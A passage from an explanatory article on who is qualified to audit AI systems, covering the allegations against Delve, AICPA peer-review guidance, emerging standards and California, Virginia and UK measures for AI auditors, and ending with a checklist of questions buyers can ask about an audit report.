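| Accountancy firm | Collecting evidence, managing conflicts of interest, writing a clear opinion | Staff who can tell whether a test of a model is any good |
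| AI audit firm | Bias statistics and the laws on automated decisions | Size, a long record and outside checks on its own quality |
| Evaluator | Finding out what a model can do, including things its developer missed | Experience of testing a company's controls and giving a formal opinion |
| Security assessor | Testing access controls and looking for ways to break in | Knowledge of whether a system treats people fairly |

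Brown observes that firms often have either the skills to test AI or training in assurance, but not both. Desai, whose own firm comes from security assessment, agrees that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Internal specialists may not fill the gap, since APRA found that many companies' own audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI.

The name on an audit report's cover is a poor guide to who did the difficult work. A reader should ask who designed or checked the tests, and whether they work for the firm or for a subcontractor.

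### Reports issued too easily

In early 2026, anonymous articles accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for passing compliance audits, of fraud. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the articles alleged that Delve generated fake compliance reports and used supposedly American auditors that were shells for dubious foreign certifiers. Their author, who goes by DeepDelver and whom The Tech describes as a former client, also claims that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them and gave clients evidence of board meetings that never took place.

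Delve's founders deny the accusations and call them a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarises a TechCrunch article in which the company said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer free new audits. In the same article, its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is far from an admission of fraud. The dispute concerns security and privacy compliance rather than tests of AI systems, and the published accusations don't prove that any particular report was false.

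The accountants' own professional body provides better evidence that some auditors do too little work. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), an official of the American Institute of CPAs says that some firms rely too heavily on outside compliance platforms in SOC 2 examinations. One warning sign is that a firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for clients that face different risks.

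American accountants can look for copied work through peer review, which firms in the AICPA's programme must have every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Reviewers could learn little about copying from a single SOC 2 file, so in May 2026 the AICPA told them to consider comparing about five files from different partners where the risk seems high. If a vendor's auditor has also reported on another supplier, a buyer can compare the two reports to see whether anything except the names has changed.

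### Who checks the auditors

Several bodies are trying to set standards for AI auditors. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Means | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 and ISQM 1 | Accountancy firms, and others that adopt them | In use |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify AI management systems | Published in 2025 |
| Personal credentials | Individual auditors | Available and voluntary |
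| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators of AI models | Published in 2025; voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Signed on 9 September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Independent verification organisations | Signed on 9 September 2026; first deadline 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia study | Independent verification organisations | Report due on 1 November 2026; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |
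| UK assurance roadmap | A future AI assurance profession | Published in September 2025; work continuing |

ISAE 3000 relies on ISQM 1, a quality standard for the whole firm that covers matters such as which clients it accepts, whom it assigns to a job and how it checks their work. A firm outside accountancy can use ISAE 3000 if it follows quality and ethics rules that are at least as demanding. The buyer should then ask who, apart from the firm itself, confirms that it does.

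ISO/IEC 42006 covers only bodies that certify management systems, so it doesn't help anyone judge a firm that measured the CV tool's selection rates.

Individuals can earn credentials from ISACA, the privacy association IAPP or BABL AI, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct. A credential shows what a person has studied, but not whether the firm gave that person enough time or access.

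The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. No regulator enforces it, so it is mainly useful as a checklist for reading an evaluator's report.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 2029 without registering. Registered auditors must meet independence standards, sign a statement that they followed the law, and show their registration number in advertisements. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board will investigate complaints about them.

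Registration won't prove that an auditor is skilled. The official summary says auditors must provide information and pay fees, but it doesn't mention an examination.

SB 813 focuses more on expertise. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same state agency will designate verification organisations that have shown they can assess the risks of AI and identify suitable ways to measure them. Working groups will advise on standards, and each designated organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year. Neither law requires companies to buy an audit.

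Virginia legislators asked a state commission to study verification organisations. Brown describes the task as finding out whether a framework for them is feasible. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it as preparation for licensing them. The group advocates AI regulation and would like to see such licensing.

Britain has started by developing the auditing profession rather than licensing auditors. In its roadmap, the government set aside £11 million for an innovation fund and brought together a group to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework. The code and framework could eventually help buyers recognise a competent auditor, but buyers can't yet look one up in an official register.

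Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from January 2028, a year before California's registry has to open, so the first auditors may have no public licence for the work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column, argues that the state has described a profession that doesn't exist.

### Extend the old profession or build a new one?

Brown thinks the profession already exists. Accountants have spent decades deciding what makes an auditor independent, how much evidence is enough and how to write a credible report. They have also extended their methods to cybersecurity, the environment and sustainability. Brown worries that people who start again will waste time and write weaker rules, and would rather they worked on technical criteria and on training auditors to test AI.

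In audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors were able to apply existing assurance standards to a new law, but they mostly checked procedures. Good rules about independence don't ensure that a profession knows how to test a recommender system.

Supporters of new bodies want the state to choose organisations based on their knowledge of AI. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the non-profit Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. The Transparency Coalition also wants licensed verification organisations, but it compares them with accountancy firms. The two camps therefore differ less than their proposals suggest.

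According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. Its witness argued that a registry without such standards would breed distrust. This is a reasonable criticism of a registry on its own, and California will have to finish the standards under SB 813 for the registry to be very useful.

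The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important harms or protect AI companies more than the public. An early version of SB 813, for example, would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person suing the developer proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that provision.

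Many people in this debate have a financial interest in it. Brown and Desai run audit firms, and the AICPA represents accountants. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another working auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. They probably would, but rules can also keep out competitors. The Center for Democracy and Technology doesn't sell audits, which is one reason to take its warning seriously.

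The best course is probably to keep the existing rules on evidence, independence and reporting, and to add two things: technical criteria written with people who understand the systems, and a public body that can stop a bad AI auditor from working, whatever the auditor's profession. Desai points out that the White House accord supplies neither, because it calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai also warns against making assurance so expensive that smaller developers can't afford it.

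### Questions to ask before relying on a report

| Question | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Did the auditor have readers like me in mind? | The work answers somebody else's question |
| Will I use the same version, settings and cut-off? | The auditor examined a different system in practice |
| Can I read the full criteria? | The vendor passed a test that was vague or too easy |
| What did the auditor test, and from which records? | The auditor reviewed paperwork that the vendor had selected |
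| What did the auditor leave out, and at whose request? | The likeliest harm lies outside the scope |
| Is the opinion about the system or about the company's figures? | A clean opinion hides a bad result |
| How big an error would the auditor have let pass? | The tolerance is too loose for my decision |
| What has changed since the audit period ended? | The report is out of date |
| Who designed or checked the technical tests? | A well-known firm had nobody who could spot a bad test |
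| Who paid, and what else does the auditor sell them? | The auditor had a reason to be lenient |
| Who inspects the auditor's work, and what can they do about bad work? | The auditor copies reports from client to client and nobody stops it |
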